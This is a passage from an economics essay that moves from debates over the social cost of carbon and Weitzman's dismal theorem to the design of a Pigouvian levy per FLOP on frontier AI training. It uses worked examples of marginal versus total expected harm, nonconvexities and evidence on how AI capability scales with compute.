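The main drawback of an average is that a government cannot use it to decide how much to cut emissions. Pindyck acknowledges in a footnote that a tax at the marginal rate needs no estimate of the right amount of abatement, because emitters will cut until cutting the next tonne would cost them more than the tax. The $81 is only a comparison of the whole programme with doing nothing. If the first three quarters of the cuts were enough to rule out both disasters, the last quarter would be worth little, but using the average would still mean valuing every tonne at $81.

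The price also depends on how large a loss counts as a disaster, even when beliefs are the same. Pindyck chose a 20% loss partly because some people in early tests thought a 10% loss was unavoidable, while others found 50% too speculative.

### Starting from a limit instead

*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, rejects marginal damage as a basis for climate policy. Morgan and Dowlatabadi, who wrote it with colleagues, built one of the first integrated assessment models in the 1990s but gave up on it after a decade, partly because it could produce almost any outcome once they allowed for uncertainty about its structure.

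The argument starts from a difference between pollutants. Ordinary air pollution disappears within hours or days when emissions stop, and much of its harm shows up within a few years. It makes sense to estimate the damage from a little more of it, because a mistake is visible and reversible. A large share of carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and by the time its effects appear, stopping emissions won't undo them. The climate may also shift abruptly into a different state, and money can't compensate for some losses, such as the end of a way of life.

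Morgan and colleagues propose that governments choose a limit, such as 2°C of warming, and work out how much emissions must fall to stay below it. The cost of those cuts then gives the carbon price. Britain moved in this direction after the *Stern Review*. Once it had binding emission targets, the government no longer needed an estimate of marginal damage to justify its policies.

Marginal damage is still meaningful for a gas as long-lived as carbon dioxide, but estimating it depends on distant centuries, about which we know little. A marginal price is also possible when the climate may shift abruptly. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, each tonne adds a small probability of crossing it, and that probability multiplied by the loss is a marginal expected harm. The argument against pricing marginal damage is stronger as a claim about evidence, since engineers know far more about the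 cost of replacing a coal plant than anyone knows about the cost of 6°C of warming. But choosing a limit of 2°C rather than 3°C still involves a judgement about that uncertain damage, made without putting a number on it.

Meeting the limit also calls for a marginal price, though one based on abatement cost instead of harm. Morgan and colleagues mention both an average cost per tonne and a price that would keep emissions on the chosen path. If each further cut costs more than the one before, a tax equal to the average cost would be too low to bring about the most expensive cuts, and the world would miss the limit.

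### The dismal theorem

Pindyck's survey-based carbon prices are finite partly because he measures losses in dollars of GDP and caps them at 99%. Weitzman instead measures losses in welfare and, at first, sets no limit on them.

The η in DICE's discounting rule also measures aversion to risk. In the standard formula, if consumption falls to a fraction C of what it is today, an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) times as much as it is now. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much when consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to 1% of today's level. As consumption approaches zero, the dollar's value rises without limit.

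The average is finite only if the probabilities shrink quickly enough. In a thin-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme outcome falls at least exponentially as the outcome gets worse, while in a fat-tailed distribution it falls more slowly. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions of warming by the end of the century that are almost identical at 4.5°C.

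| Warming of at least | Thin-tailed (exponential) | Fat-tailed (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

In Pindyck's deliberately harsh damage formula, warming of T degrees leaves the world with 1/(1 + T) of its consumption, so 10°C eliminates 91% of consumption. With η = 2, an extra dollar in the future is worth on average 13 times as much as a dollar today under the thin-tailed distribution, and the average is infinite under the fat-tailed one.

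Earlier work had already found similar examples. Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid when we have to learn about a risk from limited experience. His theorem needs four assumptions.

- Aversion to risk stays above some positive level however low consumption falls.
- Nobody knows how widely the growth of consumption can vary, so people have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations.
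- Before they see any data, people favour no particular spread. Very large values get a low probability, but one that declines only as a power of the spread.
- Nothing puts a floor under consumption.

If growth follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and people know its spread, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite. But people don't know the spread, so they have to average over all the spreads that the data allow. The result is a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but never thin enough to make the expected value finite. According to the dismal theorem, society should therefore be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one certain extra unit of consumption in the future.

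Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. The paper gets a finite answer by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce a small risk to its own survival. For example, suppose society values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption and faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. With η = 2, society should pay up to 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If survival is worth only 100 times consumption, roughly the figure for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the value society places on its survival, which nobody knows.

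Climate change is the paper's example, but the argument could apply to any risk with no clear upper limit. Weitzman mentions several, including pandemics, nanotechnology and "runaway computer systems", but considers climate change more worrying.

### Putting a limit on the loss

In his reply, Pindyck accepts the fat tail but rejects the idea that an extra dollar can become infinitely valuable. Zero consumption means death, and people do not pay unlimited amounts to avoid a small risk of death, so the value of an extra dollar should stop rising at some point as consumption falls. The table below applies Pindyck's formulas with η = 2 and holds that value constant above a chosen temperature.

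| Value stops rising at | Average value of a future dollar, thin tail | Average value of a future dollar, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| no limit | 13 | infinite |

With a limit at 8°C, where consumption has fallen by 89%, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher value because it makes moderately severe warming more likely. Pindyck is therefore right that a fat tail does not by itself justify a higher carbon price. But Weitzman's concern still holds in the last column, since moving the limit from 10°C to 20°C changes the thin-tailed result by 3% and the fat-tailed result by more than 60%.

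Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of an asteroid that might wipe out humanity and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. Under the standard formula, society should pay however small the probability, even far below one in a billion. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

Nordhaus also doubts that the tails are fat enough. The theorem's conclusion holds only if, as consumption approaches zero, its probability shrinks more slowly than the value of a dollar grows. Nordhaus looks at ten-year changes in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The probability of a collapse falls roughly with the fourth power of the share of output that remains, so halving that share makes a collapse about 16 times less likely. For collapses of more than 70%, the exponent is 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. Taking 3 as a representative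 value, Nordhaus concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to be infinite. On the usual definition of the exponent, the threshold would be 3, which is still above Weitzman's 2. However, the estimate for the deepest collapses is close enough to 2 to leave some doubt, and the data include no global catastrophe.

Another reply is that warming has a physical limit. Nordhaus infers from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds such limits plausible but insufficient, because the result is still infinite if consumption would reach zero at some temperature below the limit. Millner considers the choice of welfare function the more serious weakness of the theorem, and also shows that other reasonable ways of representing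 ignorance produce thin tails.

Weitzman later came close to the critics' position. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), he calls an infinite carbon price "an absurd result" and presents the theorem as a warning not to ignore extreme outcomes. The remaining dispute is over how much those outcomes should raise a finite price.

### A finite margin with an infinite total

Imagine a 1% chance of a catastrophe of unknown size. It would cost $2 trillion with probability one half, $4 trillion with probability one quarter, $8 trillion with probability one eighth, and so on without end. Each size adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. A safety measure that prevents every catastrophe up to $1,024 trillion, but none larger, is worth $100 billion. A measure that lowers the chance of every size by a thousandth has infinite value, even though it looks far more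 modest.

A measure has finite value if the changes it makes to the probability of each loss, multiplied by the size of that loss, have a finite sum. This can be true even when the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus points out two ways it can happen. A policy may be unable to prevent the worst outcomes, so those outcomes are equally bad with and without it and don't affect the comparison. Or its benefit may add an amount to welfare that doesn't depend on what happens in the tail.

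If policy does affect the whole tail, total and marginal expected harm usually become infinite together. In Weitzman's 2013 model, one more unit of abatement raises future consumption by the same percentage in every outcome. The value of that unit therefore depends on the same average as total welfare, so a fat enough tail with η above 1 makes both infinite.

Millner derives a precise condition for a policy that makes the tail thinner. Suppose that at high temperatures consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ) and the probability density of warming falls in proportion to T^(−g), where more abatement may raise g. Both total welfare and the marginal value of abatement are finite if

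g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

and neither is finite otherwise. DICE has γ = 2, and a well-known theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity has g = 2, so η must be below 1.5. The 1.45 in DICE just passes and Weitzman's 2 fails. With a steeper damage curve that Weitzman has proposed, η would have to be below 1.15. If abatement raises g far enough, the marginal value is infinite at first and becomes finite once the programme is large enough.

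Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, study a related case in which the marginal value is infinite but the right amount to spend is finite. They use the dismal theorem's setting, where society can move consumption into the future with certainty. The first unit saved has infinite expected value because future consumption might otherwise be zero. Once society has saved something, consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the next unit has a finite value. If future consumption will equal today's with probability 99% and will otherwise be zero, then with η = 2 and no discounting, society should save about 13% of its present consumption. If the chance of ruin is one in 10,000, it should save about 3%. The result depends on savings that survive the catastrophe, which is why Horowitz and Lange stress that the analysis must consider the return on an investment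 and the value of a dollar in the same outcome. Millner doubts that any climate policy offers such certainty.

People can't pay more than they have to remove a risk, but the compensation they would demand for accepting one has no upper limit. In Weitzman's formula for survival, with η = 2 and survival worth 1,000 times consumption, people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction in exchange for about 0.1% more consumption. For a risk of 1 in 1,001 or more, no amount would be enough, because even unlimited wealth would raise their welfare by only a thousandth. The compensation for a 0.5% risk is therefore infinite, even though the marginal price of risk is finite.

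For a levy on AI training, the important question is which catastrophes the extra compute makes more likely. In the formula H(F) = p(F) × L, compute changes only the probability, so if the expected value of L is infinite and more compute raises the probability at all, total and marginal expected harm are both infinite. Because expected harm is zero without frontier training, the total can be infinite while the marginal rate is finite only if earlier compute added infinite expected harm and the last FLOP affects only losses of limited size. That could happen if the first dangerous models created the most extreme risk and further training mainly made smaller accidents more likely. If the loss has any upper limit, though, both quantities are finite, and a government can choose between them on other grounds.

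## Why an efficient levy charges the margin

If the loss from an AI catastrophe has an upper limit, a government could charge either marginal or average expected harm per FLOP. Economists favour the marginal rate because it leads developers to the amount of training at which benefits exceed expected harm by the most. This rate can be correct even if it raises more or less revenue than the total expected harm. But the argument for it assumes that small steps lead to the best amount of training, and it can fail badly if most of the danger comes with the first step.

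### From society's aim to a rate per FLOP

Write B(F) for the benefit of a year's frontier training after developers have paid for chips, electricity and staff. The argument has three premises.

1. Society wants benefit minus expected harm, B(F) − H(F), to be as large as possible.
2. Developers add compute until one more FLOP gains them no more than the levy they pay on it.
3. Apart from the expected harm, what developers gain is what society gains.

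At the best level of training, F\*, one more FLOP adds as much benefit as expected harm, so B′(F\*) = H′(F\*). Below that level, another FLOP would do more good than harm, and above it the reverse is true. Developers who pay a levy of t per FLOP stop where B′(F) = t. The government can therefore bring training to F\* by setting t = H′(F\*).

The third premise is a simplification. The right rate is lower if, as Albrecht argues, compute has benefits that developers can't charge for, and higher if part of a developer's gain is business taken from its rivals.

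On the steep harm curve, for example, expected harm rises with the square of compute and reaches $1 trillion at 10^28 FLOP. Suppose the year's first block of 10^18 FLOP brings a benefit of $300, and the benefit of each further block falls linearly to zero at 10^28 FLOP. Developers who pay no levy will train up to that point.

| Levy per 10^18 FLOP | Compute (FLOP) | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm | Revenue |
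|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10^28 | $1,500 billion | $1,000 billion | $500 billion | none |
| $75 | 7.5 × 10^27 | $1,406 billion | $562 billion | $844 billion | $562 billion |
| $120 | 6 × 10^27 | $1,260 billion | $360 billion | $900 billion | $720 billion |
| $200 | 3.3 × 10^27 | $833 billion | $111 billion | $722 billion | $667 billion |

The best rate is $120, where the last block brings $120 of benefit and $120 of expected harm. A levy of $75 raises revenue equal to the total expected harm from the training that still takes place, but it is too low because the last block then brings $75 of benefit and $150 of expected harm.

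The $200 levy is too high because it equals the marginal harm at the untaxed level of training. Baumol and Oates (1971) warn against this mistake in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*. In their example, a factory's smoke does 50 cents of damage per unit of output, but would do only 20 cents once the factory had made the best adjustments. The right tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would reduce smoke too much.

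### Finding the rate

Nobody has observed the best level, so a government could start from current marginal harm and adjust the levy each year as training changes. In the example, the levy would be $200 in the first year, then $67, $156 and $96, slowly settling at $120. Baumol and Oates doubt that such a process always settles, and a small change to the example shows why. If every block were worth half as much, the $200 levy would exceed the value of even the most valuable one, so training would stop. The first FLOP does almost no harm on the steep curve, so the next levy would be zero and training would return to 10^28 FLOP. Training would then keep stopping one year and restarting the next.

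Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, are more hopeful. They suggest that the tax authority could calculate the rate at the end of each period from the total that all firms report. Firms already predict the prices of their inputs, and after a few periods they should be able to predict the tax as well. The authority would need to know only the harm curve, whereas to set a fixed rate in advance it would also need to know the benefits, which developers know better.

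When nobody can estimate the harm, Baumol and Oates propose that the government choose an acceptable level of pollution and raise a uniform tax until firms reach it. The level may be wrong, but firms reach it at the lowest possible cost, because each one cuts back until a further cut would cost more than the tax. Baumol and Oates cite a comparison of water-quality policies in which uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

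### Uncertain harm

A levy on AI training would have to be based on expected harm, since nobody knows the actual harm. Kaplow and Shavell prove, for a single polluter, that a government can do no better than to tax expected harm. In their model, the polluter knows the cost of reducing pollution but the government does not, and neither knows how much harm the pollution will do. An ideal planner who knew the polluter's costs would minimise the cost of control plus the expected harm. If the tax equals the expected harm at every level of pollution, the polluter minimises the same sum and so chooses the same level.

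The proof assumes that harm and control costs are unrelated. Kaplow and Shavell find this reasonable for pollution, since a chemical's effect on the body has little to do with the technology for removing it. The assumption is less reasonable for AI, because a new training method that makes models much more capable could make training both more dangerous and more profitable, which would raise the cost of cutting back. A large amount of training would then be a sign of higher harm, so the rate should rise faster with compute than the expected harm curve alone implies.

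### Revenue above or below the harm

The revenue from the efficient levy equals the remaining expected harm multiplied by the harm elasticity at F\*. On the steep curve the elasticity is 2, so the $120 levy raises twice the remaining harm. On the flattening curve, harm rises with the square root of compute, so the elasticity is 0.5. With the same benefits, the best level is then about 8.2 × 10^27 FLOP and the rate is about $55. The levy raises $452 billion, half of the $903 billion of expected harm. LibreTexts' *Pigouvian Taxes* includes an exercise on whether the revenue from such a tax would be enough to compensate the victims, with a hint that it matters whether marginal harm is increasing or decreasing.

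Raising the rate to close the gap would make society worse off. On the flattening curve, a levy would have to be about $135 to cover the expected harm, and developers would respond by cutting training to 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The training they gave up would have brought $251 billion of benefit and $161 billion of expected harm, so society would lose about $90 billion a year.

A surplus is harmless too. On the steep curve, the early blocks do almost no harm, but developers pay the same $120 for each of them as for the last one because a flat levy has only one rate. Kaplow and Shavell describe a permit scheme that would collect only the harm. Each permit covers one block and carries a usage fee equal to that block's marginal harm, so the first permit would have a fee of almost nothing and the six-billionth a fee of $120. Developers would bid up the low-fee permits until the price plus the fee was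 $120 for every permit, so they would train exactly as much as under the flat levy. The fees would add up to $360 billion, which is the expected harm, and the other $360 billion would go to the permits' first owners. The scheme requires marginal harm to rise with compute. If it fell, the permits meant for the last blocks would have the lowest fees, and developers would use those first.

### Why efficiency does not require paying the victims

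The levy influences developers through what they pay, so who receives the money doesn't affect their decisions, but it can affect victims' decisions. Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, conclude that compensation is unnecessary, and harmful if victims can protect themselves, because full compensation removes their reason to do so. A payment that doesn't depend on what victims do avoids this problem.

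The classic example is a railway whose steam engines throw sparks onto neighbouring land. Pigou used it to illustrate uncompensated damage, and Coase used it in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) to argue against compensation. A farmer who receives the market price for burnt crops does not care whether they burn, so plants land near the track that would otherwise be too risky. In Coase's figures, this doubles the damage, and paying for it makes even one train a day unprofitable. The railway closes, although running two trains a day without compensation would have added $20 a year to the value of production.

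Ruffin gives a simpler version in *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*. The railway earns $100 from one train a day or $150 from two. The farmer earns $150 from one field or $160 from two, and each train burns $60 worth of crops in each field. The table shows the total value to society.

| | No fields | One field | Two fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trains | $0 | $150 | $160 |
| One train | $100 | $190 | $140 |
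| Two trains | $150 | $180 | $70 |

The best outcome is one train and one field. If the railway has to compensate the farmer in full, the farmer plants the second field to earn another $10. The railway then owes $120 for a train that earns $100, so it stops running the train and the total falls to $160.

Now suppose the railway pays for the damage but the money goes to a third party. The farmer bears the fire losses and leaves the second field empty, since planting it would earn $10 and lose $60. The railway does not add a second train, which would earn $50 and cost $60 in tax. The total stays at $190. Two neighbours could also reach this outcome by bargaining, as Coase stressed, but the people at risk from an AI catastrophe cannot all negotiate with the developers.

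How much compensation would weaken victims' precautions against AI harm depends on the kind of disaster. Hardly anyone would take less care of their life because their heirs might receive compensation. But a bank that could recover all its losses from an AI-assisted cyberattack would have less reason to keep good backups. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, shows that payments to victims have no role in efficiency when victims cannot choose how much of the harmful substance reaches them. An equal payment to every citizen would not weaken anyone's precautions either.

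The size of the levy also depends on what it would cost the victims to avoid the harm. Coase imagines a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could remove the smoke for $90, but the residents could avoid it for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A tax of $100 would lead the factory to spend $90 on a problem that $40 could solve. Similarly, if screening orders for synthetic DNA could remove a biological risk for a tenth of the expected loss, the levy should reflect the cost of screening instead of the loss, provided that someone does the screening.

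### Who bears the uncovered cost

This may not satisfy someone who asks why developers should pay $452 billion when their training causes $903 billion of expected harm. Other people bear the rest, including many who have no say in the training and may gain little from it.

An economist would reply that this objection is about who should pay, whereas the rate per FLOP determines how much training there will be. A government can pursue the two aims separately. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) compares eight types of policy, including taxes, subsidies, permits and legal liability. A government could design all eight to be equally efficient, but they would distribute the costs differently. On the flattening curve, it could keep the $55 levy and collect the missing $451 billion through a fixed annual charge on the industry. Developers would still have $546 billion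 left, so the industry as a whole would have no reason to train less.

A single rate usually cannot be efficient and also exactly compensate the people harmed. *Externalities as Commodities* reports a model by Trenery Dolbear in which a per-unit pollution tax could not be expected to do both.

The reply is correct about the rate, but it does little for the people who bear the risk unless a government makes the transfer. Raising more money also has a drawback. Ruffin cites Gordon Tullock's argument that people compete for tax revenue and can waste much of it on lobbying. On the steep curve, the $120 levy makes society $400 billion better off and raises $720 billion. If competition for that money wasted more than 56% of it, society would be better off without the levy. That much waste is unlikely, but the possibility is a reason not to raise the rate just to collect more.

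### When small steps lead to the wrong answer

Suppose that any amount of frontier training brings $1 trillion a year of expected harm and $500 billion a year of benefits, and that further compute adds no harm. This could happen if the danger came from the existence of one sufficiently capable model. Once training has begun, another FLOP does no further harm, so the marginal levy is zero. Developers train as much as they like, and society loses $500 billion a year in expectation.

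The same thing can happen without a sudden jump. If the benefits in the flattening-curve example are halved, so that the first block is worth $150, marginal benefit equals marginal harm at 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The levy there is $67, and training slightly more or slightly less would make society worse off. Yet the total benefit at that level is $599 billion and the total expected harm is $742 billion, so society would be $143 billion better off with no frontier training. Developers go ahead because the levy costs them only $371 billion.

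Marginal benefit also equals marginal harm at about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, where society loses $179 billion. A small change in compute in either direction would reduce that loss, so the two can be equal at a minimum of net benefit as well as at a maximum.

Comparing marginal benefit with marginal harm reliably identifies the best level if marginal benefit falls and marginal harm rises over the whole range, because net benefit then has only one peak. Economists call failures of this kind of condition nonconvexities. Murty's *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (2006) describes two papers from 1972 that connect them to pollution.

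Starrett's paper starts from the fact that a firm harmed by pollution can always shut down. The firm's output can't fall below zero, so beyond some point more pollution does it no further harm. In AI training, the corresponding limit is a 100% chance of catastrophe, which the steep curve reaches at 10^29 FLOP. Compute beyond that point would add no expected harm, so the marginal levy would be zero even though the danger would be at its highest.

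Baumol and Bradford show that if pollution does enough damage to other firms, an economy with a corrective tax can meet every marginal condition without being at even a local maximum. Ruffin's railway example has a related problem. If the farmer has already planted two fields when the railway arrives, the tax is $120 per train and no train runs. Neither side can gain by changing its plans alone, so the total stays at $160 instead of $190.

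Economists disagree about how closely pollution and nonconvexity are connected. Starrett analysed a market in rights to pollute, where a victim could shut down and offer an unlimited number of rights for sale. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution to the problem*, attribute the nonconvexity to the structure of that market, not to pollution itself. They argue that air and water can absorb only a limited amount of waste, so the number of rights should be limited too. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* also rejects any special connection between harmful externalities and nonconvexity. Murty finds that Starrett's problem remains for harms that firms can keep increasing, such as those from greenhouse gases. A levy on AI training does not need a market in rights, so the shapes of the benefit and harm curves matter more to it than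 this dispute.

Derivations of the corrective tax often leave this problem out. Freeman and *Limitation of Pigouvian Taxes* (1980) both assume an interior solution, meaning that the best level is above zero and the slopes are equal there. Kaplow and Shavell note in a footnote that if the harm curve has the wrong shape, gradual adjustment may lead to a local peak instead of the highest one.

The remedy is for a government to calculate total benefit minus total expected harm at each peak and compare the best result with zero, the value of having no frontier training. If every peak is below zero, it should not allow the training, whatever the marginal levy would be. Coase made the general point in his 1960 essay, reprinted in *The Firm, the Market and the Law*, that "this problem has to be looked at in total and at the margin."

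A government therefore needs to know total expected harm to decide whether to allow frontier training, but total harm is not the right basis for the rate. Suppose again that any training brings $1 trillion of expected harm, but that the benefits are $1.5 trillion, as in the first row of the table of levies. Training is now worth allowing, and the efficient levy per FLOP is still zero, because cutting back would lose benefits without reducing the risk. No flat levy could recover the $1 trillion. Developers would train less as the rate rose, so the levy could raise at most $750 billion, at $150 per block. A government that kept raising the rate to recover the full amount would end the industry at $300 per block and lose $500 billion in net benefits.

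## How expected harm might rise with training compute

The efficient levy depends on the slope of the harm curve, which nobody has measured. If a year's frontier training of 10^28 FLOP carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the marginal rate could be anywhere from about $3 to $200 per 10^18 FLOP, depending on which smooth curve is fitted to that figure. Research on AI capabilities narrows the range only a little, because it shows how models improve with compute but not how much more dangerous they become. Estimates of the probability and size of a catastrophe also differ by more than a factor of ten, and the levy changes in proportion to each.

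### Four curves through one point

On all four curves below, training with 10^28 FLOP carries a 1% chance of a $100 trillion loss, as in the worked example. Total expected harm at that point is therefore $1 trillion, an average of $100 per 10^18 FLOP.

- On the proportional curve, every FLOP adds the same expected harm.
- On the quadratic curve, which is the steep curve used so far, doubling compute quadruples expected harm.
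- On the logarithmic curve, the risk is zero up to 10^25 FLOP and then rises by a third of a percentage point each time compute grows tenfold.
- On the saturating curve, p = p_max(1 − e^(−x)), where x is compute divided by 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The risk rises quickly at first and then levels off just below a ceiling, p_max, of about 1.007%. At 10^28 FLOP, x is 5.

The logarithmic curve is H(F) = $1 trillion × ln(F / 10^25) / ln(1,000). Its slope is $1 trillion / (6.91 × F), or about $14.50 per block when F is ten billion blocks of 10^18 FLOP. On the saturating curve, the marginal rate is the average rate multiplied by x / (e^x − 1), and that factor is 0.034 when x is 5.

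| Harm curve | Marginal levy per 10^18 FLOP | Revenue at 10^28 FLOP | Share of total expected harm recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $100 | $1,000 billion | 100% |
| Quadratic | $200 | $2,000 billion | 200% |
| Logarithmic | $14.50 | $145 billion | 14.5% |
| Saturating | $3.40 | $34 billion | 3.4% |

The last column is the harm elasticity written as a percentage. The revenue figures ignore any cutback by developers.

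Total expected harm can be high even where the rates are low, as in the last two rows. On the saturating curve, the first block of the year adds $503 of expected harm and the ten-billionth block adds $3.40, because by then the risk has almost reached its ceiling. On the logarithmic curve, marginal harm falls in inverse proportion to compute, so the levy raises $145 billion a year however far training goes beyond 10^25 FLOP, while total expected harm keeps growing. Because marginal harm falls all the way along both curves, a government would have to compare total benefit with total harm before relying on either rate.

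### The price of a large cut

A government might also want to know what a large reduction in training is worth. On the logarithmic curve, cutting the year's compute from 10^28 to 10^26 FLOP lowers expected harm from $1 trillion to $333 billion. That is a reduction of $667 billion for 9.9 billion fewer blocks of 10^18 FLOP, or about $67 per block. This figure is the AI counterpart of Pindyck's carbon price.

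The same 99% cut in compute is worth $100 per block on the proportional curve, $101 on the quadratic curve and $96 on the saturating curve. Across all four curves, the values differ by a factor of 1.5, whereas the marginal rates differ by a factor of almost 60. The values are closer because every curve starts at or near zero and reaches $1 trillion at 10^28 FLOP, so the cut removes most of the harm on any of them.

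That makes the price of a large cut useful when nobody knows the shape of the curve, but only for deciding whether to make the cut. Under the benefits assumed earlier, the first block is worth $300 and the value falls linearly to zero at 10^28 FLOP. Cutting to 10^26 FLOP would then lose about $148 of benefit on average for each block avoided and prevent only $67 of harm, so the cut would not be worth making. A $67 levy would not produce that cut anyway, because developers would still train with 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Reducing training to 10^26 FLOP would take a levy of $297.

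### A sharp threshold

The risk might instead jump at a threshold. Suppose the whole 1% risk appears when the year's training passes 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The block that crosses this threshold adds $1 trillion of expected harm, and every other block adds none. At 10^28 FLOP, the marginal levy is therefore zero, although total expected harm is the same $1 trillion as before.

Spreading the step over a range makes the rate finite but no easier to use. If the risk rises evenly from zero to 1% between 4.5 × 10^27 and 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the marginal harm is $1,000 per block inside that range and zero outside it. If the range is a hundred times narrower, the marginal harm inside it is $100,000 per block. A tax authority that misjudged the range's location by a few percent could charge nothing where it should have charged a prohibitive rate.

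In practice the authority would not know where the threshold was, so its estimate of expected harm would rise gradually with compute. If it thought the threshold was equally likely to lie in each tenfold range above 10^25 FLOP, up to some distant limit, it should expect harm to follow the logarithmic curve. The levy at 10^28 FLOP would then be $14.50, even though the true curve is a step.

One reason to take seriously a sudden jump in expected harm as training compute rises is that AI systems may come to speed up AI research so much that progress sustains itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this with a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the research that a unit of compute can do on automated tasks.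 Each doubling must also automate the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people do not become the bottleneck.

Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the historical data are too noisy to support one. Still, the efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that a small difference in the returns determines whether progress accelerates or fades.

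This is evidence that a step could exist, but a tax authority could not use it to predict the FLOP count at which one would occur. Tadepalli's model includes the compute used to run trained AI researchers but not training compute.

### How capability rises with compute

Measuring the harm curve directly would require catastrophes, so researchers can study only its first stage, the effect of compute on what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests, or benchmarks. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

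Comparing models within each of three Meta Llama families helps isolate the effect of compute, because models in the same family share a training method and differ mainly in size. Capability rises roughly linearly with the natural logarithm of training compute, by an average of 0.168 points per unit. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 points, compared with a gap of 0.56 points between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The slope is uncertain because it comes from only three families and ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 among them.

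How capability appears to grow with compute depends on the scale used to measure it. A score that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute seems to favour the logarithmic harm curve, but the same models' time horizons grow faster. A model's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Ho and colleagues find that time horizon grows exponentially with their capability score, multiplying by e^3.69 for each point. Together, the two results imply that time horizon rises with compute to the power 3.69 × 0.168, or about 0.62, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about four times as long.

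Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate this power more directly by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They obtain 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. A single slope fits both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattens somewhat at the highest compute, partly, it seems, because the largest models were trained on too little data for their size.

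The levy then depends on how the chance of catastrophe relates to these measures. The table below assumes that each possible relationship holds exactly and that the compute used to train the leading model grows in proportion to the year's total.

| Chance of catastrophe is proportional to | Harm elasticity | Marginal levy per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score above the level reached at 10^25 FLOP | 0.14 | $14.50 |
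| Time horizon | 0.45–0.62 | $45–62 |
| Square of time horizon | 0.91–1.24 | $91–124 |
| Fourth power of time horizon | 1.8–2.5 | $180–250 |

All four rows are consistent with the data. A model that can work alone for a month may be slightly or many times more dangerous than one that can work alone for a week, and a capability score isn't enough to tell which.

The estimates also require a long extrapolation, because the example's 10^28 FLOP is nearly 300 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Whitfill and colleagues' comparison. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports the same general pattern across a wider set of models but notes that many of the best performers, such as OpenAI's o1, are missing because researchers have no compute figures for them. In more recent data, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.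 Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better algorithms, so the rise in capability over time is only partly an effect of compute.

### From capability to risk

A capable model does little harm if nobody can misuse it and its developer controls it well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues against using training compute alone as a regulatory criterion, partly because FLOP counts do not reflect how companies distribute a model or how widely the economy adopts it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise calls compute an unreliable proxy for risk and adds that even a direct assessment of capabilities is not a full risk assessment. These objections are mainly about comparing one model with another. A uniform levy has to track average risk, which can still rise with compute even if two models with equal compute carry very different risks.

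Others trust compute more. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers it a sufficiently reliable predictor of the performance and risks of most existing language models, and argues that there is not yet a better way to evaluate existential risks. Compute could be the best method available for those risks and still be inaccurate.

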